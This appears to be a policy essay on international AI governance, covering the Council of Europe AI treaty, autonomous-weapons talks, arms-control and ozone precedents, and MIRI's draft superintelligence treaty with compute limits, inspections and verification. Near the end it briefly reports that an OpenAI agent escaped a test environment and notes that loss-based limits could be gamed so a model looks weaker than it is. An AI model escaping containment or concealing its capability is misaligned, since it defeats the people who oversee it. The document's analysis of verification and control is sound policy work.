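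The treaty requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. It lists principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Governments must assess the risks of AI systems and keep reviewing them. They must give people an effective way to complain when a system has significantly affected their rights. They must also tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine.

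Most of these duties leave each government to decide how far to go. For example, a party must consider whether to ban uses of AI that it judges incompatible with human rights, but the treaty itself bans none. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists prohibited practices. The treaty sets a low minimum, and parties may protect people more than it requires.

The negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The United States reportedly wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a country chose otherwise, while the EU wanted to include companies. Under the compromise, the principles apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A country must also address the risks from all other companies, either by applying the treaty's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it may change later. Ukraine chose other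 measures when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. One country could therefore regulate its AI companies by law while another relied mostly on guidance, and both could claim to comply.

Parties also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with applicable international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. It covers research on systems that are not yet available for use only if testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy.

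Most of the harm the treaty addresses falls on a country's own residents, such as people wrongly denied a benefit by a biased system. Under the decentralisation theorem, each country would decide such matters itself. Human rights treaties rest instead on the principle that people's basic rights should not depend on what their government prefers. But that principle calls for some outside check on governments, and the AI treaty provides little. Each country will report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine a government or order it to change a law.

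### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU had ratified the treaty a month earlier. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists no date of entry into force, so the treaty apparently still binds nobody more than two years after the first signatures.

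The EU's ratification counts as one of the five the treaty needs, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. The EU also joined on behalf of its 27 countries, so those three will probably have to come from the 19 members outside it, such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

China has not signed the treaty. The United States signed it under President Biden, but his successor opposes global governance of AI, so ratification is unlikely. Until a signatory ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it will not, it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, which is a very light duty because the text is so flexible.

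### The margin of appreciation

Flexible wording can still constrain governments if someone else decides when they have gone too far. A court in Strasbourg does this for the Council of Europe's main human rights treaty, the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. The court allows governments a "margin of appreciation", some room to apply the same right differently according to local conditions.

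The leading case is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). Richard Handyside had published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren, written by two Danes, that included advice on sex. English courts convicted him under an obscenity law, fined him £50 and ordered the seized copies destroyed. Handyside argued that suppressing the book was not necessary in a democratic society, since it was on sale in Denmark and several other countries. The Strasbourg court ruled against him by 13 votes to one. It reasoned that European countries had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge what their own society needed. But it added that this margin of discretion "goes hand in hand with a European supervision".

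In *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981), the British government cited moral opinion in Northern Ireland, which still treated sex between men as a crime. This time the government lost, because the law interfered with a most intimate part of private life and the great majority of member states no longer thought it necessary to punish such conduct. So the margin narrows when a right is especially important to a person or when most countries have come to agree.

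This approach would suit many disputes about AI, and the court has already applied the 1950 convention to one. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), police apparently used facial recognition to find a man who had carried a cardboard figure of a protester on the Moscow metro. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. But the Council of Europe had already expelled Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and the judgment was unlikely to change police practice.

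The AI treaty has no court of its own. People in the 46 member states can still bring cases under the older European Convention on Human Rights, but people in Canada, Japan or the United States cannot. The United States, which has the most frontier developers, could therefore join the AI treaty and have wide discretion in applying it, without any judge to supervise how it uses that discretion.

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

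An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Governments have added five protocols on particular weapons to the treaty, including one that banned blinding lasers in 1995. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision.

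The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and informal meetings began the next year. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017, and in 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked the experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. Support for negotiating on the resulting draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts' chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. A conference of all the parties opened in Geneva on 16 November.

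The United States proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States and Russia both argued that existing law already governs warfare, and Russia also raised procedural objections. Britain, France and Germany suggested starting negotiations without deciding whether the result would be binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol.

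Most countries backed the last group. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support binding rules and about a dozen that oppose them. At the conference, the campaign recorded 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Many of these countries do not want to ban every autonomous weapon. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for prohibitions on those that target people and on those whose effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. China has also expressed support for a ban, but it defines the forbidden weapons so narrowly that few would qualify.

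The American and Russian argument has some merit. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon a soldier uses. But it defines the results a commander must avoid without specifying how much control over the machine is enough. For instance, it sets no limit on how long a drone may search for targets on its own. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, considers the existing rules insufficient partly for this reason.

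### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the drafting in Geneva for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty. At the start of the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it was reduced to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

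At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

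The parties adopted the text on 21 November. The experts will write an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one because the experts must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. But the United States or Russia can still block the instrument in 2028.

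Bostrom and colleagues' warning about vetoes applies strongly to a body of 128 parties. Even if each party had only a 1% chance of blocking a text, at least one probably would. The opposition in Geneva was deliberate, so more time for drafting may not overcome it. As ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) observes, any deal that needed every party's consent was likely to be weak.

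Requiring consensus makes a country with a large army more likely to stay in the talks, because it can block any rule it opposes. A rule it rejected would not bind it anyway. Governments that want stricter rules can write a treaty elsewhere, as they have done twice after talks under the CCW disappointed them.

### The landmine and cluster munition treaties

In May 1996 the CCW's parties restricted anti-personnel landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to conclude a ban by the end of the following year. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, among other changes, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, and it entered into force in March 1999.

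Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after CCW talks stalled in 2006. In December 2008, 94 countries signed a ban, which took effect in 2010. The United States then supported a weaker protocol under the CCW that would have allowed newer cluster munitions. About 50 countries objected that it would legitimise weapons they had just banned, and the protocol failed in 2011. The consensus rule therefore also let supporters of a strict ban block a weaker agreement.

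Both treaties changed what their members did. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and by the end of 2023 members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks. *Landmine Monitor* recorded a fall from about 25 casualties a day from mines and similar explosives in 1999 to about nine in 2013, though the end of several wars and money for clearance also contributed. Some countries outside the treaties also changed their behavior. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, and open international trade in them almost stopped.

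But China, India, Russia and the United States never joined either treaty. Recorded casualties had risen again to about 16 a day by 2023, many of them in Myanmar, which is not a party, and in Syria and Ukraine. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States began sending cluster munitions there in 2023. Because Russia had stayed out of the landmine treaty, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew from it in 2025 and 2026 so that they could use mines to defend themselves.

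Autonomous weapons would be harder to restrict in this way. A country can make itself safer by clearing mines from its own fields, but giving up autonomous drones would not protect it from a neighbour's. Many armies could also replace landmines with other weapons at modest cost, whereas drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. Compliance would be harder to check too, because inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a software update may be enough to make a remotely controlled drone autonomous. A treaty without the major military powers might still discourage some companies from making such weapons and some governments from buying them, but it would do little to restrain those powers directly.

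The UN General Assembly offers another way around a veto because it decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that required consensus. Days later the Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3. But countries could still decline to join the treaty. Russia never signed it, and the United States signed but did not ratify it.

### Breadth, strictness and speed

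Cihon and colleagues' trade-off between breadth and depth applies to all these cases, and time adds a further cost.

| Negotiation | Time taken | Strictness | Major powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI treaty | About two years to write; apparently not in force two years after signing | Broad principles, with choices about companies | China has not signed; the United States has not ratified |
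| Autonomous weapons talks | 13 years so far | No binding rules | All take part |
| Landmine treaty | 14 months to signing, 29 to entry into force | Complete ban on anti-personnel mines | China, Russia and the United States outside |
| Cluster munition treaty | 22 months to signing, 42 to entry into force | Ban with narrow technical exceptions | China, Russia and the United States outside |

The willing countries finished the two strict treaties quickly because they could refuse exceptions and let the objectors leave. The Council of Europe kept the United States in its talks by making the duties on companies optional in practice. The autonomous weapons talks have kept every country involved, which has weakened their content and slowed their progress.

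A human rights treaty can still protect people in Norway if China doesn't join, but a single country can undermine a ban on publishing dangerous open-weight models, because a model published there can be downloaded elsewhere. Countries that want such a ban need the major developers' home states to join, so they may have to accept a weak first text and try to strengthen it later.

### How governments tightened the ozone treaties

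The best precedent for that strategy is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 required countries to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures", but it did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported severe losses of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in refrigerators and aerosol cans, by the end of the 1990s, and gave developing countries ten more years.

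In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China and India, which had stayed out, joined within two years. In 1992 the parties moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996. Every UN member had joined by 2009, and countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

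The parties could act this quickly partly because the protocol lets them speed up cuts to chemicals it already covers through an "adjustment". An adjustment binds all parties after six months without new ratification, whereas an amendment, which is needed to add a new chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it. If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. They have always reached consensus on adjustments, but a government thinking of holding out knows that the others could outvote it.

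Trade limits gave outsiders a reason to join. From 1990, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members. Later they also had to ban CFC exports to non-members and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt if the parties found that it complied with the protocol anyway. As more countries joined, those that stayed out had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell products containing them. South Korea, a large exporter, joined in 1992. The effect of the trade limits is hard to separate from that of the fund and the growing scientific evidence, but the limits at least removed any commercial advantage of staying out.

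The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. They decided in 1993 that this was not feasible, because customs officers could not tell which goods to stop. A ban on all products designed with an uncertified AI model would have the same problem.

### Why ozone was easier

The ozone treaties do not show that weak treaties generally grow stronger. Governments can also strengthen the CCW by adding protocols, but they have added none since 2003. The AI treaty resembles the CCW in that every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. It also has no trade limits. Some members could write a stricter protocol for themselves, but nothing in the treaty would press the others to join.

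Governments also had stronger reasons to protect the ozone layer than they have had so far to restrict AI. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion over the long term. The expected benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, were about $3.6 trillion, or about $1.4 trillion if no other country acted. The United States, the leading producer of the chemicals, therefore had good reason to cut them whatever other countries did. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes.

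No comparable estimate exists for AI, and experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. There is also no substitute that offers the economic and military benefits of frontier AI without the risks. CFCs had little military value, whereas the United States and China each fear that restraint on AI would help the other. Compliance was also easier to check for CFCs, because a tonne of CFCs is the same everywhere, whereas what developers can get from a given amount of computation keeps increasing.

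In both cases, a few companies in a few countries make most of the product, so an agreement among their governments would cover most of the problem. The adjustment rule would also be useful for AI. If a treaty used a compute threshold, its members could vote to lower it as training became more efficient, without waiting years for every parliament to ratify the change. The United States and China would first have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

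## Inspected limits: nuclear safeguards and a draft treaty on superintelligence

The Montreal Protocol relies mostly on governments' own reports of what they make and trade. But a state that thinks a rival's cheating could threaten its survival may accept a common limit only if outsiders inspect every country the limit applies to, as they do under the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, adapted that model to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their draft treaty would stop every country from building superintelligence until someone could do so safely.

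### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 parties. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because each had tested one before 1967. The other parties promise never to acquire any. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those five countries promise to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith.

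The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise through safeguards. Each state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material, and inspectors audit it much as accountants audit cash. For each plant and period, they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant holds whole fuel rods, the amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero. If it processes liquids or powders, small measurement errors can hide a theft. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and in a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and film storage rooms. Scher and colleagues cite IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and count over 700 declared facilities.

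Accounting cannot find material that a state never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them look for undeclared material. More than 140 states have accepted such an agreement, but the NPT does not require it.

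The IAEA has little power to punish a state. Its board of 35 governments reports a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But the Council's permanent members are the same five nuclear states, and each has a veto. The board reported Iran in 2006 after years of concealed work, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015 in exchange for sanctions relief, and the United States left that deal in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors had given other governments years of warning, but could not make them agree on a response.

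### Unequal status and the right to leave

Many governments resent a treaty that lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to the rest, especially because the five have not disarmed. Some countries have also benefited from staying out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual rule against selling to states without full safeguards, which gave India access to much of the nuclear trade that other countries had given up weapons to get.

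A member may also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A country can therefore acquire much of what it needs for a bomb while it is a member, then leave and keep it. North Korea joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw. It suspended the notice in June 1993, a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of it remained. It tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite repeated sanctions.

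Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy thought possible by the 1970s. The NPT deserves some of the credit, but American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also gave them less reason to build a bomb.

### Limits on training and chips

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, so it would endanger everyone, no matter who built it. A partial halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

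The draft therefore sets worldwide limits on the computation used to train a model. The table also shows how long each amount of computation would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring, and on a data centre with 100,000 of them. These times assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their top speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 chips | Time on 100,000 chips |
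|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval | Up to 7 days | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approval and approved methods | 7 days to 2 years | Under 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Over 2 years | Over 3 hours, or slightly less |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ | Banned | Over 73 days | Over 17 minutes |

Scher and colleagues describe the main limit on training compute as slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. But their example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, used three times the limit, and models above the EU's threshold used more than ten times the limit. The draft would thus push new training well below the frontier, though developers could keep running their existing models.

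Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

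The 16-chip threshold works for the main limit because an unregistered cluster would need two years to reach it, which is a long time to hide a training run. It works less well for older models, because the same cluster could reach the limit for those models in 73 days, and anyone can already download the weights of many powerful models. The draft forbids such use, but detecting it would be difficult.

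### Research, inspections and outsiders

Limits on chips would not stop developers from finding ways to train better models with less computation. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general training methods, into training across scattered clusters and into faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and could place auditors in organisations whose work was close to the restricted subjects. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff.

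An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would direct a technical body that runs the inspections. Any member could request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member's country. The host would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The draft models this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council votes to stop it. If either the United States or China blocked an inspection, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, which the draft explicitly gives a role.

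Members would not sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. If a country or company worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and which is not a UN member. The draft suggests copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants through an agreement with the United States.

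The withdrawal clause is meant to prevent another North Korea. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. The other members could still use force against it afterwards. A government that left in bad faith would probably refuse to give up its chips, so the clause depends on whether the others would fight over them.

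### What inspectors can check now

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find these small clusters, a government would depend on sales records, legal duties to report and informants.

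Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are used for. A data centre of 100,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations a year at the speed assumed in the table. If inspectors failed to account for 1% of those operations, the missing share would be enough for about 30 forbidden training runs. Plutonium plants pose the same problem on a smaller scale. One remedy is to slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than answering users did, so slow connections would largely prevent training while still allowing the chips to answer users. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match.

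Existing chips do not have security features that inspectors could trust from a distance, so for now the draft requires people on site or chips that are switched off. In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist secret tampering by a government, an estimate that Scher and colleagues still consider relevant. Less secure versions might take only months. Manufacturers would then need more time to make the new chips. Adding security features to existing chips might take one or two years, if governments already knew where those chips were.

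Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that, given enough political will, inspectors could probably verify many agreements even if governments needed them very soon. But most of the methods they examined require years of research first, and little of that research was under way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, found almost no work on the hardest case, in which a government directs chip designers, cloud companies and users to deceive the inspector together. One of the few exceptions was a set of grants worth $4.1 million in 2024, a tiny fraction of the cost of one large data centre.

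Checking research is harder still, because a new training method may exist only in a few people's heads. Developers also have commercial reasons to conceal what an inspector most needs to see. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a research group that evaluates AI, access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up its own work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's main conclusions but omits most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic removed details that might help competitors. METR at least saw that evidence, which an American laboratory might not show to a Chinese inspector, or a Chinese laboratory to an American one.

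Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces the company's plan to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would track measures such as how much AI research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. This could show what useful inspection looks like, although the company, unlike a state bound by a treaty, can still end the arrangement.

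### Why a compute limit weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of *C* operations made *t* years from now would achieve as much as a run of *C* × 3*ᵗ* does today. To keep the same protection, the limit would have to fall to

10²⁴ / 3*ᵗ*.

After a little over four years it would reach 10²², below which the draft requires no report. After five years it would be about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s could perform in three days. Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary offices and eventually home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold by itself.

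A fixed compute threshold looks even weaker after the model releases of 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. The California and South Korean laws that set their threshold at 10²⁶ may therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world, though these laws may count further training that McCandlish's figure leaves out.

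The draft treaty would slow the decline by restricting research. It would also let the head of the technical body lower the limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This procedure is much faster than amending most treaties, but either country could keep an outdated limit in place.

### Limiting capability instead

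On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI would therefore allow progress in steps, whereas the draft treaty would halt it, possibly for decades.

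The proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *eᴸ*. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing each time between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested the measure a week before Altman and Brockman's post. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

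Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss takes account of better training methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. More computation probably explains part of this, but such a limit would apply whatever the cause. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to computation for this reason.

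Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised three objections to a limit based on loss:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and write code.
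- Developers could game it. For example, a company could leave the kind of text used in the test out of its training data, so that the model appeared weaker than it was.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where the limit would not apply.

Average losses are also hard to compare across companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 140, the one that divides it into 200 tokens averages 0.70 per token and the one that divides it into 250 averages 0.56. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this, as long as everyone used the same test text. Kaplan's objections are harder to meet because they concern abilities that the test never measures.

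OpenAI's post also leaves out most of what would make a limit binding. Constantin notes that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. Acting alone does have a drawback, however. OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

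Governments should use a compute threshold to decide which projects inspectors examine, and capability tests during training to decide whether a project may continue. A compute threshold can apply before training starts, and an inspector can check the chips without seeing the model. Someone can check a capability only by running the model, which by then already exists. The draft treaty includes part of this arrangement, since its technical body would test models trained between the two thresholds and could lower the limits if those models proved unexpectedly capable. It should also test models after reinforcement learning.

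### Who would restrain the enforcers

A body strong enough to stop superintelligence might abuse its power. Under the draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty for all members if they both agreed. Other countries could make suggestions but not vote. Scher and colleagues compare their council to the board that oversees nuclear safeguards, but that board has 35 members and none has a veto.

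The power to use force is the most dangerous part of the draft treaty. A member could strike a suspected project on "credible evidence", and the council would review the strike afterwards. Countries that never joined would not have agreed to these rules. Because the council decides by consensus, neither the United States nor China would have to accept a ruling against itself. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, while inspectors were still looking for them. Evidence about a hidden training run could be just as ambiguous. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers reject its use against a distant threat.

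Scher and colleagues accept the risk of abuse but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up in control of superintelligence, with little public oversight. They also want enforcement powers to be narrow and open to scrutiny, and they forbid using a strike as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but it is a stronger argument for a treaty than for this council. Governments could add members, let a qualified majority order inspections, and bar any country accused of a breach from voting on its own case, all without weakening the limit.

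### Secret projects

Someone could break the treaty by using unregistered chips, or a few researchers could look for a method that needs hardly any chips. Scher and colleagues rely on several imperfect ways of detecting violations, including satellites, interviews and asylum for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing may be more effective here than in nuclear programmes, because employees on a secret AI project might believe that it threatened their own families.

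Still, a superintelligence treaty would have to work better than the NPT. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons after 1970 or while staying out of the NPT, and it remained useful. Scher and colleagues say that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so a treaty that failed as rarely as the NPT would not be good enough, although it might delay the danger while researchers worked on safety.

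### Lost benefits and doubts about the danger

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would hurt the industry and give up useful abilities and the American lead. They would keep existing models available and exempt safe projects, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, from the limits. This would preserve many of the benefits people already have. It would do less for a patient who needs a treatment that only a more capable general model would help find, especially if the halt lasts for decades.

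Whether such limits are reasonable depends on the size of the danger, and experts disagree about that. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues point out that even 10% is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power. But engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from how its components have performed, whereas the figures for AI are mostly judgement. Other people's estimates of one in ten will not persuade a government to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories if it thinks the chance is one in ten thousand.

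For the same reason, the drafters do not expect governments to sign their text soon. They describe starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after the two countries had tested ways to verify them. The first steps would be useful even if the two governments never accepted the full treaty, because each would learn more about what the other was building.

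### What members could still decide

The draft has no rules on political speech, sexual images, privacy, facial recognition, AI in schools or most other questions on which countries' values differ. The draft's limits on chips, training and research are formally minimum restrictions, so a government could set stricter ones. A government could also ban chatbots altogether or use them to censor its citizens, as long as nobody exceeded those limits.

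Countries could also adapt existing models to their own languages and norms. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Retraining a model of 70 billion parameters on a billion tokens of local text would therefore take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, 4% of the amount that requires a report.

A modest new national model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text, would take about 8 × 10²² operations to train. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it in writing, after the technical body had gained access to all the code and training data. Either could refuse, and the draft does not limit them to safety reasons. China could in principle block a Taiwanese model that called Taiwan a country, and the United States could block an Iranian one. Inspectors should be able to refuse a model only on the grounds that it is dangerous, as in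 the EU's common review of crops, and they should have to give their reasons to someone other than the two governments that sent them.

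## The 2026 proposals for an international AI institution

Researchers wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence, and no government has adopted it. Governments' own proposals in 2026 were more modest, and none yet gives anyone the power to stop a dangerous model. Leaders from 20 countries called for an international AI institution, France persuaded companies to sign a declaration, Britain announced plans for the G20, and China founded an organisation in Shanghai.

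### The September call

Norway and Finland led the group that published a joint statement on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the original signatories as the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Turkey. Two days later, Albanese, one of the signatories, announced the Medicare breach.

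The signatories want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

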